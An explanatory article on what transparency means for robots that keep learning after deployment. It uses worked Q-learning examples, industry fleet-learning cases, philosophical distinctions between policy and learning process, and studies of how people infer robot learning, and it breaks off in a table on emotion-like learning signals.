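# Transparency in robots that learn during deployment

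## What does transparency mean for a robot that learns in use?

In human–robot interaction, transparency is the degree to which a person can get the information about a robot's inner state that they need for their purpose. Transparency is easier to achieve when the robot's behaviour is fixed, because a person who has learned how it behaves can keep relying on that knowledge. If the robot keeps learning after deployment, that knowledge may no longer hold. The robot may take a different route on Thursday from the one it took on Monday, and a person in the corridor may be unable to tell whether it has improved, broken down or tried something out.

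### How a robot learns a route

A household robot might carry medicine from the kitchen to a resident's bedroom, through either the hall or the living room. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. A reward is a number the designer assigns to an outcome, such as 10 for reaching the bedroom and −1 for each room crossed on the way. In reinforcement learning, the robot learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, and it needs to keep a running record of how good each choice has proved. In many methods that record is the Q-value, the robot's current estimate of the total future reward from taking an action in a situation.

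Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, revises the estimate after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the situation, a is the action, r is the reward that follows, and s′ is the situation the robot ends up in. The maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The term in brackets is the temporal-difference error, the gap between what the learner expected and what it got.

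Suppose the robot is in the kitchen, and its estimates are 6.5 for going through the hall and 4 for going through the living room. If it always took the action with the higher estimate, it would never find out whether the 4 was right, so it sometimes explores by taking an action its estimates do not favour. One morning it goes through the living room, receives a reward of −1 for the crossing, and reaches a spot where the best next action has a Q-value of 10. With γ at 0.9 and α at 0.5, the choice now looks worth −1 + 9 = 8. The error is 4, so the estimate rises from 4 to 6, which is still below the hall's 6.5. A second detour gives an error of 2 and raises the estimate to 7, so the robot now prefers the living room. The two detours looked identical to the resident, but only the second changed the robot's policy.

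The resident could also have shown the robot what to do. In learning from demonstration, a person steers the robot through the task and the robot adjusts its policy to choose what the person chose in each situation, without using a reward. Small errors compound when a robot learns by copying, according to *π∗0.6* (2025), an account by the robotics company Physical Intelligence of one of its models. A slightly misplaced gripper puts the robot in a situation unlike its training examples, where a larger mistake is more likely. The company therefore adds corrections, in which an expert takes over by remote control when the robot goes wrong, and then practice, in which the robot learns from the results of its own attempts.

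A table of Q-values is practical for a small flat but not for a robot that works from camera images. Current systems use vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn images and a worded instruction into movements. How these systems estimate the value of an action varies. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a reward of 1 when an attempt ends in success and 0 otherwise. It builds on implicit Q-learning, a variant that drops the maximum in the formula above and instead favours the better actions already in the data. Physical Intelligence trains a value function that predicts how many steps remain until the task is done, so an action counts as good if it shortens the prediction. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) has the robots imitate their own successful attempts and needs no value estimate for its updates. A designer who wants to show people what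 a robot has learned therefore has different information to work with in each case, and sometimes there is no Q-value to show.

### Who or what changes the robot

A robot can learn during deployment in three ways. A user may teach it on the spot, it may improve through its own trials, or its maker may retrain the policy on data from many robots and send out an update. The three differ a lot in how much of the learning people nearby can see. A user who teaches the robot is present at every lesson. When the robot learns by trial and error, the people who live with it see the trials but usually not the reward. They may see none of the learning behind an update, because the data may have been collected elsewhere.

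Of the ways a robot can learn in use, retraining by the maker has the clearest commercial record. Physical Intelligence (2026) describes two companies that run its models at customers' sites: Weave Robotics, whose robots fold laundry in a San Francisco laundromat, and Ultra, whose robots pack orders in American warehouses. When Physical Intelligence included Weave's data in the early, general stage of training, missed grasps fell by 42% and human interventions by half. At Ultra, a remote worker steps in when the model has trouble, and the intervention becomes training data for the next version.

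Real robots also learn from their own trials, but mostly before they reach customers. Physical Intelligence reports that practice and corrections more than doubled the rate at which a robot made espresso. In demonstrations held after this training, the robot served drinks from 5:30 in the morning until 11:30 at night, and robots trained the same way folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home and assembled 59 chocolate boxes in a factory.

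Two experiments from 2026 shortened the delay between a robot's attempts and the updates to its policy. Wang and colleagues ran 16 two-armed robots on eight tasks, including restocking groceries and brewing tea. A central learner updated one policy using pooled data from the robots' attempts and occasional human takeovers, and periodically sent the policy back to the robots. Average success reached 95%, typically after a few hours of real-world operation. *Learning from Fleet Experience* used up to 96 robots. Operators marked each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the scene. For every failure, the method searched the successful attempts for segments resembling the last few seconds before things went wrong, and gave the actions in those segments more weight in training. On a phone-packaging task, success rose from 79.2% to 98.3%.

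The test in that second experiment used two robots that had contributed no training data, which matters more for transparency than the success rate does. They performed better because of events they had no part in, so a person who had watched either of them from the first day would have seen nothing that explained the improvement. Robots on the same task could also run different versions of the policy during learning, so two identical machines side by side might act differently.

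There is less evidence about owners who teach robots at home. The people who correct Physical Intelligence's robots are expert teleoperators, and those who step in for Weave and Ultra work remotely for the companies. 1X (2026), which makes a humanoid home robot named NEO, announced that NEO could use a video model to turn any request into a new ability on demand, and presented this as the robot starting to learn on its own. But a fixed policy can carry out an instruction for the first time without changing. NEO would be learning in the sense that matters here if the experience lastingly changed what it does the next time.

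This mismatch affects how far older research applies. *Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues* (Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues, 2019), a review of work on robots and virtual characters, found that one of the main reasons for studying explainability was to help a human teacher choose more informative examples. This assumes that the teacher is in the room with the robot, but in the laundromat and the warehouse the teaching happens elsewhere.

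### Enough information for what?

In the doctoral dissertation *Making Robot Behaviors Automatically Transparent* (University of Washington), Walker (2025) calls a system transparent if it gives the people who interact with it sufficient information about its internal state to accomplish their objectives. Reading out a weather forecast does not make a robot transparent under this definition, because the forecast contains no information about the robot's internal state. The definition requires sufficient information, but more is not automatically better. Walker considers a robot hazardous if it overwhelms its human partners with status messages.

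An older approach lists the information a robot should provide. In *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots*, Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2017) argue that a user should be able to request an accurate account of the robot's capabilities, goals, progress, sensory inputs and reliability, along with reports of unexpected events. They found earlier definitions too narrow. Under the Principles of Robotics of the EPSRC, a British research funder, transparency means only that a robot should not deceive vulnerable users about being a machine. Other researchers required only that a robot raise an alarm when its own behaviour seems abnormal, but Theodorou and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees the robot will recognise its own misbehaviour.

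Such a list has the advantage that a developer can work through it, but it has no item for learning. The medicine robot could answer every item correctly on Monday and again on Thursday without anyone finding out that the answers had changed, or what had changed them. Walker's test catches this omission whenever somebody's purpose depends on the change. The test's drawback is that "sufficient" has no fixed meaning, so somebody has to decide whose objectives count. Asking users whether they have enough information doesn't settle the matter, because, as Walker notes, people who rate their own awareness of a situation do not know what they do not know. This is one reason to be wary of questionnaires.

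A third definition sorts the information by level. Situation awareness-based agent transparency grew out of research on aircraft cockpits, where a pilot has to perceive what is around the aircraft, understand what it means and predict what will follow. In Walker's summary, the first level supports understanding of what the robot is trying to do, the second of why it is doing so, and the third of what should happen next. A display for the medicine robot might show that it is going to the bedroom, that it is going through the living room because that route has proved better, and that it will turn left at the sofa. Learning makes the third level ambiguous, because "what next" can mean the next turn or what the robot will do next week after ten more trips. A display might show the turn correctly and still leave the resident with the wrong idea about next week, because understanding what the robot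 has learned is separate from understanding how it learns.

Transparency can also mean nearly the opposite, where a transparent tool is one that its user stops noticing, like a good pair of glasses. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (Mazzola, Ali and colleagues, 2025) borrows the term "transparency-in-use" from Andrada, Clowes and Smart for an artefact so easy to comprehend that the user's attention stays on the task. The paper distinguishes this from information transparency, the disclosure of how a system functions, and argues that robots should have both. In a robot that learns, the two conflict. A resident who has stopped noticing the medicine robot gains little from a daily bulletin on its Q-values, and the bulletin would make the robot noticeable again. Yet the first time the robot comes through the wrong door, the resident notices it and wants an explanation.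 Probably a learning robot can have transparency-in-use only between noticeable changes, and needs information transparency when one occurs.

The word "transparency" may encourage people to confuse these meanings. *Transparency in artificial intelligence* (Larsson and Heintz, 2020) traces the word's appeal to a metaphor in which knowing is seeing, so that people associate understanding with light and clarity, and ignorance with darkness and black boxes. Transparency therefore sounds good before anyone has asked what it is for. The metaphor also suggests that the thing worth seeing is inside the object. The paper cites Ananny and Crawford's alternative of looking across a system of people and machines rather than into one part of it. That advice applies literally to fleet learning. Someone who could read a warehouse robot's policy would find the new behaviour there, but the reason for the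 change would lie in a training run and in the mishaps of other robots.

### Legible, predictable, interpretable, explainable

Robotics papers use several related words loosely. Among the 32 papers that Wallkötter and colleagues reviewed, the titles used the terms transparency, explainability, expressivity, understandability, predictability and communicability. The definitions were nearly the same, each describing the ability of a robot or character to convey its internal workings to a human. The finer distinctions are still worth keeping because learning does not affect all of these properties in the same way.

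Legibility is how easily a person can infer a robot's goal or reason from its behaviour. Predictability is how well a person can foresee what the robot will do next. Mazzola and colleagues apply this distinction to movement, where a legible motion is distinctive enough to reveal an unknown goal and a predictable motion matches what an observer who already knows the goal expects. Suppose the bedroom and bathroom doors are next to each other at the end of the hall. A resident who knows that the robot is going to the bedroom expects it to move in a straight line. A visitor who doesn't know would learn more from an early, exaggerated swing towards the bedroom side, but the resident might find that movement odd.

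People can learn to predict a robot with a fixed policy by watching it repeatedly, even if they don't know the reasons for its behavior. That familiarity is lost as soon as the policy changes. Legible movement should remain easier to understand because a visitor can read it at first sight, provided the robot hasn't learned to shorten the movements that made its intent clear.

Mazzola and colleagues define explainability as the robot's ability to communicate the reasons behind its decisions, and interpretability as a more detailed view of the model's inner workings. The medicine robot's table is interpretable, since anyone can see that 7 is higher than 6.5. "The living room has worked out better lately" would be an explanation of the same choice. A large neural network has no such table. Physical Intelligence's model is built on a vision-language network with five billion parameters, and Walker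 observes that a learned policy's decision may trace back only to differences between numerical features that mean nothing to a user. Someone then has to generate an explanation, which can be wrong about the network. Larsson and Heintz treat explainable AI, the research field that works on generating such explanations, as narrower than transparency because it focuses on the model and leaves out matters such as who owns the data and whether users have the background to understand what they are told.

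Wallkötter and colleagues define explainability broadly enough to include a robot's glance or gesture if it lets an observer infer how or why the robot acts, so a robot that one paper describes as legible may count as explainable in another. Two of the definitions they collected concern learning. Chao and colleagues, who wrote about robots that choose which questions to ask a teacher, used transparency to mean that the robot reveals what it knows and what is still unclear to it. Arnold and colleagues defined explainability as a policy update that the robot gives to the human to make serious failures in joint work less likely. On that view the person is also a learner, and their mental model, or working picture of how the robot behaves and learns, goes out of date each time the policy changes.

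### Transparent to whom

Walker sorts a robot's users by role. Earlier research distinguished bystanders, teammates, supervisors, operators who select the robot's actions by hand, and mechanics who adjust its hardware. Walker adds adapters, who make persistent changes to how the robot behaves.

In the medicine robot's household, a visitor who meets it in the hall is a bystander and needs to know which side it will pass on. Legible movement is enough to show this, and the visitor doesn't need to know the history of the robot's policy. A carer who loads the tray is a teammate. Her timing depends on the robot's, so she needs to know its plan and to be warned when its usual route changes. A daughter who checks from her office that the medicine arrives is a supervisor, and she needs to tell exploration from failure. Walker notes that even without learning, a robot that has finished can look the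 same from outside as one that is waiting. A robot that explores may also go the wrong way on purpose, which the daughter could mistake for failure.

The resident who wants the robot kept out of the living room is an adapter, and adapters need the most transparency. Walker holds that a person who changes a robot has to understand how the resulting behaviour will perform in other scenarios. If the resident shuts the living-room door one afternoon, the robot might learn to avoid the living room, to avoid all shut doors, or nothing that lasts beyond that day. Without some idea of what the robot learns from, the resident cannot tell whether to shut the door again or try something else.

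People in the same role can differ in expertise. Theodorou and colleagues expect non-specialists to prefer an overview, perhaps no more than a completion bar, and developers to want low-level detail. They also cite research by Tullio and colleagues in which people without a technical background did not retain information about sensor inputs but could grasp basic ideas of machine learning, so the resident with the door may be able to do the same. The developer's advantage is temporary. Walker accepts that a robot's creator has a mental picture that corresponds precisely with reality "for at least a short period", but every policy update shortens that period.

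People's roles can also change within minutes. In Walker's example, someone at home watches a robot idly, steps in when it enters a forbidden room, and soon afterwards tries to repair its configuration. Fleet learning puts one person in two roles at once. A remote worker who rescues a parcel for an Ultra robot is supervising that robot, but the rescue is also used to train the next model, so the worker helps change how other robots will pack. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, operators who only marked attempts as successes or failures shaped a policy for up to 96 machines without supplying any movements during that stage. By Walker's test they are adapters, so a transparent system has to show them how their marks affect the policy. The packer at the next bench plays no part in the training and mostly needs to know where the arm is about to go.

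## How does understanding the learning differ from understanding the learned behaviour?

Understanding a robot's learned policy means being able to tell what the robot will now do in a given situation, and why. Understanding its learning process means being able to tell what the robot is learning from, how far its learning has progressed and how its behaviour will change next. A person can know exactly what a robot will do at a junction without knowing what would make it do something else.

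### Two robots that both turn left

Robots A and B both use Q-learning, and each can turn left or right at a corridor junction. Robot A's Q-values are 0.60 for left and 0.58 for right, and Robot B's are 0.90 and 0.10. Leaving exploration aside, each robot takes the action with the higher value, so both turn left. They have the same policy at this junction, and an observer could not tell from watching them turn that their Q-values differ.

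Then someone parks a trolley in the left-hand corridor, and each robot gets a reward of zero for turning left. There is no later reward to count, so the temporal-difference error is zero minus the old estimate, and with a learning rate of 0.5 the estimate changes by half that error. A's error is −0.60, so its estimate falls to 0.30. That is below its estimate of 0.58 for turning right, so A turns right next time. B's error is −0.90, so its estimate falls to 0.45. That is still above its estimate of 0.10 for turning right, so B drives at the trolley again. B would change its choice only after four failures in a row, as its estimate fell to 0.45, 0.225, 0.1125 and then 0.056. Both robots applied the same rule to the same event, although to someone in the corridor A now looks clever and B looks broken.

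Even the Q-values aren't enough to predict what the robot will do next. With a learning rate of 0.01, one failure would lower A's estimate for left only from 0.60 to 0.594, and the estimate would drop below 0.58 on the fourth failure. This slower version of A would switch at the same moment as the original B, though their Q-values are very different. To predict the switch, a person needs the current values, the learning rate and some idea of what gives the robot a reward of zero.

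Anyone who has to cross the junction now only needs to know the robot's policy. How the robot learns matters to people who want to change it or have to plan around its changes. If a resident wants both robots to turn right, one bad trip is enough to teach A, but a resident who expected B to learn as quickly might well give up after two.

Teaching a robot also requires knowing what it has learned so far. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*, by Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, describes a person who shows a robot arm how to insert one leg of a chair and expects it to add the others by itself. The teacher doesn't know whether the arm has learned to insert legs correctly or will break them. The review describes this as a gap between what the robot has learned and what the person thinks it has learned. Even a teacher who knew every detail of the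 learning algorithm would still have to find out where the current policy goes wrong before choosing the next demonstration. A person can predict the robot's next action from the policy alone, but teaching the robot or predicting how it will change requires some understanding of both the policy and the learning process.

### Neither kind guarantees the other

A maker could publish its learning rule in full and still produce a robot whose policy nobody can read. The Q-learning formula fits on one line. A deep Q-network replaces the table of values with a neural network, and the formula stays much the same, but the values now come from a very large number of interacting parameters. Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* describes how an observer could understand the algorithm that trained an image-classifying network but not the algorithm that the training produced. Given the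 input and the network's weights, the observer could in principle trace the response of every artificial neuron, and would still not know why the network classified the image correctly or how much each neuron contributed.

Learned behaviour can also be easy to follow when the learning that produced it is not. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022), which covers methods for explaining agents that learn from reward, describes a technique called CUSTARD. It produces a decision tree, a flow chart of questions about the situation that ends in an action. During training, however, it uses neural networks to work out which questions to ask. A user can follow the finished tree from top to bottom and learn nothing about the experiences that led to its questions.

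Suppose a household robot follows the rule "if the living-room door is shut, take the hall". The resident understands the rule but may not know where it came from. An engineer may have programmed it, or the robot may have learned it from bumping into the door or from a demonstration the resident gave last winter and has forgotten. The origin does not affect what the robot does today, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to remove the rule, because a new demonstration might overwrite a habit learned from demonstration and leave an engineer's instruction unchanged.

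People can also misuse a readable rule when they don't know where it came from. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) recounts a model, described by Caruana and colleagues, that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. This was accurate for the patients in the data, because those with asthma had received more aggressive treatment and so survived more often. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that made the prediction true. The problem lay in how the data came about, so reading the rule more carefully would not have revealed it.

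A list of the robot's experiences is also not enough to recover its policy, because their order can matter. Suppose someone steers robot A left twice, and it earns a reward of 1 on one trip and 0 on the other. If the reward of 1 comes first, the estimate goes from 0.60 to 0.80 and then to 0.40, and A will turn right. If the reward of 0 comes first, the estimate goes from 0.60 to 0.30 and then to 0.65, and A will turn left. Neural networks that train on small batches of data in random order are similarly sensitive to that order. Without a record of it, even a network with two adjustable numbers could be impossible to trace back to its data, although anyone could read the numbers.

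### What changed between two policies

After the trolley, A has a new policy at the junction. B has learned something without changing its policy, like the medicine robot on its first detour. People in the corridor mostly need to know about changes like A's. The change from an old policy to a new one is a third thing to understand, besides the learning process and the policy itself. A visitor who arrives after the change could fully know A's policy without knowing that it is new. An engineer who knows the learning rule could still not know which situations last night's update affected.

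People don't know a robot's policy in full, so they need help seeing what an update changed, even though the old and new policies in principle contain all the information needed to compare them. A warehouse robot's policy covers every image its camera might record. After an update, the packer at the next bench wants a short list of the situations where the new version acts differently in ways that affect her. There is little research on producing such lists. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025), a later and larger review with the same title as that of Milani and colleagues, counts 176 works that explain policies and names only two in its group on comparing one policy with another. One of them, by Amitai and Amir, summarises the disagreements between two agents, which could presumably be earlier and later versions of the same robot.

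Such a list could correctly say "now turns right at the junction" for A, but it wouldn't show how easily that change could reverse. If A's first right turn also brings no reward, its value for right falls from 0.58 to 0.29, just below the 0.30 for left, and A goes back to turning left.

### How philosophers have divided transparency

Lipton separated three ideas that people had been calling transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the input and the model's parameters in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. The third idea, algorithmic transparency, concerns the learning algorithm. For linear models, which add up weighted inputs, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. Lipton thought this might give some confidence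 in a model that has to retrain itself while in use, and noted that deep learning lacked this assurance.

This is the closest earlier idea to transparency of the learning process, and it already concerned learning in use. But a proof of convergence is about where learning ends up. Q-learning with a table also has such a proof, under certain conditions, and the proof doesn't show whether a robot will switch after one failure or after four. Lipton also wrote mainly about supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, and deliberately set reinforcement learning aside. When a robot learns by trial and error, its actions partly determine what it learns from. If A starts turning right and this works, it collects evidence about the left-hand corridor only when it explores.

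Simulatability is also an imperfect match for transparency of the policy. Lipton observed that a decision tree may be far too large to understand as a whole even when the path to any single decision is short, and suggested that simulatability might need to be split into two types. A resident might understand why a robot made one turn without understanding its whole policy. People can also often predict a robot's behaviour well from watching it, without access to its calculations.

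Later writers kept Lipton's terms but sometimes changed their meanings. *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) still uses "algorithmic transparency" for the training process and its dynamics. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses it for models whose mathematical path from input to output is open to scrutiny, which is a property of the finished model. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) nests the ideas, so that any simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This nesting is close to true by definition if algorithmic transparency refers to the path from input to output. If the term refers to training, as Lipton meant, the nesting would contradict the claim that process and policy are independent, but it fails because a person can work through the rule "door shut, take the hall" in a second without finding out how the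 robot learned it.

Creel divides transparency by layers of a computing system. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the system runs. Structural transparency is knowing how the code implements that algorithm, and run transparency is knowing what happened on a particular run, including the hardware and the input data. Creel argues that any one of these can exist without the others. In balloon-borne telescopes, for instance, cosmic rays can flip bits in the equipment and corrupt the data, and inspecting the algorithm or the code would not reveal the corruption.

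The distinction between process and policy does not match these layers. Creel notes that a machine-learning system contains at least two algorithms, the one that guides the learning and the one that results from it. Creel puts both under functional transparency but encourages others to subdivide, and process and policy would be one such subdivision. Understanding a robot's learning also requires run transparency, because the learning rule does not show what the robot experienced. If there had been no trolley and a faulty sensor had reported the zero, Robot A would still have switched to the right. An engineer who fully understood Q-learning and had checked every line of code would need to look at the log to find out why.

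Creel's account covers only the opacity that troubles skilled creators and users, and sets aside cases where people receive information they cannot understand. A published learning rule could therefore count as transparent for Creel even if the resident learns nothing from it. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, identifies the underlying ambiguity: "transparency" may describe either a property of an AI system or how well placed people are to know things about it. Walker's test of sufficient information concerns people's position, so whether a published formula passes depends on who reads it.

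Some philosophers of science make a distinction about deep neural networks that sounds almost identical to the one between process and policy. They use "how-opacity" when nobody understands how a network changes itself in response to data, and "what-opacity" when nobody knows what in the data the network has picked up on. They argue that the two are independent because researchers can reduce one without affecting the other. For example, particle physicists removed the information about a particle's mass from the data and found that a network could no longer tell signal from background. This showed them that the network had relied on mass, but not how training had led it to do so.

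Still, a policy can remain partly opaque after what-opacity is removed. A resident might predict every turn a robot makes without knowing that it steers by the colour of the carpet. She would know what the robot will do but only partly why, and she would discover this when somebody replaced the carpet and the robot's turns changed.

### How surveys sort the explanations

Researchers in explainable reinforcement learning disagree about how to classify explanations of learning. Milani and colleagues sort methods into three classes. Feature importance methods explain single actions by what the robot perceives at that moment. Policy-level methods describe long-term behaviour. The third class, "learning process and MDP", appears to cover learning. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a formal description of a task as a set of situations, actions and rewards, with the probabilities that an action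 leads from one situation to another.

Much of that class consists of methods that explain a present choice by facts about the task. In work by Cruz and colleagues, an agent might report that its chosen action has an 85% probability of success, against 38% for the alternative. Other methods split the reward into meaningful parts, such as speed and safety, and show how much of each the agent expects from an action. These are useful explanations of what the agent does now, but they don't show which experiences shaped it.

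Milani and colleagues list only two of the 49 papers in the survey's sample, by Dao and colleagues and by Gottesman and colleagues, as identifying the training experiences that influenced a policy. Gottesman's group looks for experiences whose removal would greatly change the Q-values at the start of a task. Removing the trolley incident returns robot A's estimate for turning left from 0.30 to 0.60, and robot B's from 0.45 to 0.90. Measured by Q-values, the incident influenced B more, although only A changed direction. Milani and colleagues also object that Dao's method identifies influential experiences without showing how to amend the training to remove an unwanted behaviour.

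Saulières sorts the methods in more than 250 papers by whether they explain a policy (176 works), a particular sequence of events (13) or a single action (90), with no category for learning. Milani and colleagues file the papers by Dao's and Gottesman's groups under the learning process, but Saulières classes them as summaries of a policy, while noting that Dao's work summarises learning. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) organises methods by the agent's model, the reward, the situation and the task, and also has no separate class for learning.

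Both ways of classifying the two papers are defensible. The methods use the training history to explain the current policy. None of the three schemes has a class for explaining how the next experience would change the policy, which is also part of understanding a learning process. One reason may be that much of the field thinks of training as something that ends. Saulières describes post-hoc explanations as ones that researchers generate after the learning phase, but a robot that learns during deployment is still in that phase while it is in use.

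A method designed to explain a policy can leave out the places where it is about to change. Amir and Amir use the gap between the highest and lowest Q-value in a situation to choose which moments to include in a summary of an agent's behaviour. Before the trolley arrives, that gap is 0.80 for robot B and 0.02 for robot A, so the summary would probably include B's junction and leave out A's. This is reasonable for showing where a wrong choice would have serious consequences, but A's junction is the one where a single bad trip changes the policy.

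These taxonomies classify each method by what its designers meant it to explain, which may differ from what people learn from it. Of 238 papers that Saulières counts as clearly within the field, 55 included a user study.

### Is present behaviour all that matters to users?

One reasonable objection is that most people don't need to know how a robot learns. Pedestrians cross the road without knowing how drivers learned to drive.

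Some research on transparent robots seems to share this view. In *Joint Action Language Modelling for Transparent Policy Execution*, Wulff, Maharjan and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe a robot's immediate next step in words as it generates the movement. They describe this as building transparency into the learning process, but the robot learns to announce its actions, and these announcements contain no information about what it is learning. In *Increasing Transparency of Reinforcement Learning using Shielding for Human Preferences and Explanations*, Angelopoulos, Mangiacapra and colleagues (2023) set out to make a robot transparent while it learns. To assess transparency, they asked participants how far they understood why the robot moved as it did and what it would do next, and how far it behaved as expected. None of these questions covered what the robot was learning from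 or what would make it change its route. Someone who answered such questions about A and B just before the trolley arrived could have given both robots top scores.

The objection is right for a visitor or a packer. If A announces "turning right" in time for people to step aside, they don't need to predict its learning. But an announcement gives only a few seconds' notice, and some people need more. A carer gets the tray ready for seven because the medicine robot usually passes then, and a daughter decides on Monday whether somebody has to be at home on Thursday. If the robot learns quickly, these decisions will outlast its current policy, so both people need to know what it may do after more learning.

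The objection also assumes that people know how the robot behaves now. Usually they know how it behaved before and assume it still behaves that way. With a learning robot, that assumption is a belief about the learning process, though they may never have put it into words. To avoid relying on that belief, a resident would have to check the robot's current policy each time, which few people would do with a machine they see every day.

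The resident needs to know whether the robot is still learning, roughly how quickly, and from what. Users like her don't need the Q-learning formula. She could use a statement such as "A may change its route after one bad trip, and B usually needs about four" to decide whether to move the trolley, and it would probably help her more than either robot's table of values.

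## How can people follow a robot's learning while it happens?

A robot that takes a bad turn may be exploring, or it may be acting on something false that it has learned. It's best to correct the robot only in the second case, but Broekens and Chetouani (2021), in *Towards Transparent Robot Learning through TDRL-based Emotional Expressions*, point out that an observer can't tell the two apart from the turn alone. After watching many turns, people may still be able to infer a lot about how the learning is going, and designers can add signals that help them infer more.

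### What people infer from watching

In most research on this question, people teach the robot. Their feedback changes the robot's behaviour, which makes it hard to separate what they understood from what they caused. In *Can you see how I learn?*, Hilpert, Baraka and colleagues (2025) therefore asked people to imagine themselves as teachers but only let them watch.

The researchers first interviewed nine people, five of whom had some exposure to reinforcement learning. Participants thought aloud while watching recordings of a Q-learning agent crossing a simulated frozen lake, a grid with holes in the ice. The researchers split the transcripts into 264 statements, of which 127 fell into four themes: the agent's goals (23), its knowledge (36), how it made decisions (50) and how it learned (18). Although the instructions had asked participants to describe the learning process rather than the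 behaviour, they spoke much more about the agent's goals, knowledge and decisions than about how experience was changing it.

The interviewers had asked what was going on in the agent's "brain", and the figure on the ice was an elf, both of which may have led people to give human-like answers. For a second study, the researchers removed the elf and reworded the questions. They recruited 34 people online to watch two simulated robots. A cleaning robot used Q-learning to find dirt and reach the exit of a room without breaking vases, and a robot arm used neural networks to learn to push a box of medicine across a table to a patient. Each person saw an early, a middle and a late clip of each robot, estimated how much of the task it had learned, and answered an open question on each theme. The researchers extracted 1,105 separate statements from the 816 responses.

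On average, people judged progress well. Their estimates rose from clip to clip and closely followed the reward the robots earned. They also noticed a reversal, rating the cleaning robot as the faster learner early on and the arm as further ahead later. Assuming that practice helps would explain the rising estimates but not the reversal.

However, the conditions were easier than those in a home. The researchers had told participants what each robot was for and what earned it reward. They had also trained both robots until each succeeded five times in a row, so participants never had to recognise a robot that had stopped improving before it could succeed. The clips also condensed the training. The cleaning robot made 10,000 attempts, but its video, made from policies saved every 500 attempts, lasted only 94 seconds. A resident who sees three trips a day would have to notice the same trend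 over weeks.

People were less accurate about how the learning worked. One observer thought the cleaning robot had split the room into four quadrants and gone through them from right to left. Another said it calculated the right path to the dirt. In the interviews, people inferred that the agent wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, though its reward did not encode safety. Observers explicitly attributed machine learning or reinforcement learning to a robot in only eight cases, while in 27 statements they said the robots learned by some form of reasoning.

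A robot that uses tabular Q-learning doesn't divide its space into quadrants or plan a path, but some of the human-like descriptions were partly right. In 90 statements, people said that a robot chose according to the outcomes it expected, which is a fair description of choosing by Q-values. The mistake was to assume that the robot also had a map or a plan, which causes no problems until an object moves. Someone who believes that the cleaning robot knows what a vase is will expect it to avoid the vase in a new place. If the table only records values for grid positions, the robot will drive into the vase and keep avoiding the empty square where the vase used to be.

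Hilpert and colleagues did not compare what people inferred with the contents of the robots' tables and networks, or measure how far separate coders would have agreed on the themes. Their counts are a rough guide to how people think about a learner, but they can't give an error rate.

### Glances and questions

Designers can have a robot signal its next action before it acts. Broekens and Chetouani describe an early example by Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal, in which a learning character looked at the objects relevant to its next action before carrying it out. The glance made the action less uncertain and gave the teacher a turn to offer guidance. It showed only what the current policy was about to do, but it helped the character learn because a teacher who saw a bad choice coming could step in before the character made it.

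A robot can show more of its learning by asking questions. In active learning, the learner chooses which examples to ask a teacher about, usually the ones where its model is least certain. Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz (2010) argued in *Transparent Active Learning for Robots* that the method is inherently transparent because each question reveals an area of uncertainty. If the medicine robot stops at a half-open door and asks whether it may go through, the resident learns that the robot is unsure what a half-open door means. The researchers had a humanoid robot called Simon ask its questions through gestures. Their pilot data suggested that the questions could make teaching more accurate and efficient, but that teachers might dislike how they changed the balance of the interaction.

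The timing of a robot's questions affects what people can infer from its silence. *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz, 2010) describes three modes, in which the robot asks on every turn, only under certain conditions, or only when the teacher requests it. If the robot asks whenever it is uncertain, silence suggests that it is confident. If it has to wait for the teacher's request, silence doesn't show whether it is confident.

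In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, Cakmak and Thomaz distinguished three kinds of question. In a label query the robot asks whether an example is right, in a demonstration query it asks the teacher to show it what to do, and in a feature query it asks whether some aspect of the situation matters. The medicine robot might ask "Was that the right way in?", "Can you show me from here?" and "Does it matter whether the light is on?" The feature query probably tells the resident most about the learning, because it names something the robot might start to rely on. When Georgia Tech announced the study in 2012, Cakmak said that people were not very good at teaching robots because they did not understand how robots learn, and compared the difficulty with training a dog.

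A robot's questions can also mislead people about what it has learned. *Here's What I've Learned* (2021) considers a robot that already knows where to stack each dish but is unsure how high to carry it. The robot learns most efficiently from questions that contrast heights, so it shows the person some movements near the table and others far from it, whether or not the dishes end up in the right place. The person sees dishes going to the wrong shelf and concludes that the robot is still confused about stacking, because they assume the whole movement reflects what the robot knows. The paper proposes that the robot model how a person will interpret each question, so that it can choose questions that show what it has and has not learned. In the kitchen, such a robot might vary the height while always stacking the dishes correctly.

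### Showing the learning error as emotion

Robots glance or ask questions before an action, whereas Broekens and Chetouani propose a signal that follows each update and depends directly on the learning. They build on a theory of emotion in which joy is a positive temporal-difference error and distress is a negative one. The robot looks pleased when an action turns out better than it estimated, and upset when the action turns out worse. Since many reinforcement learners already compute this error, the designer only has to connect it to a face, a posture or a voice.

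For example, a robot might receive a reward of 1 each time it puts the medicine on the bedside table. Its estimate starts at 0, and its learning rate is 0.5. No later reward follows, so the error is 1 minus the current estimate.

| Delivery | Estimate before | Error | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
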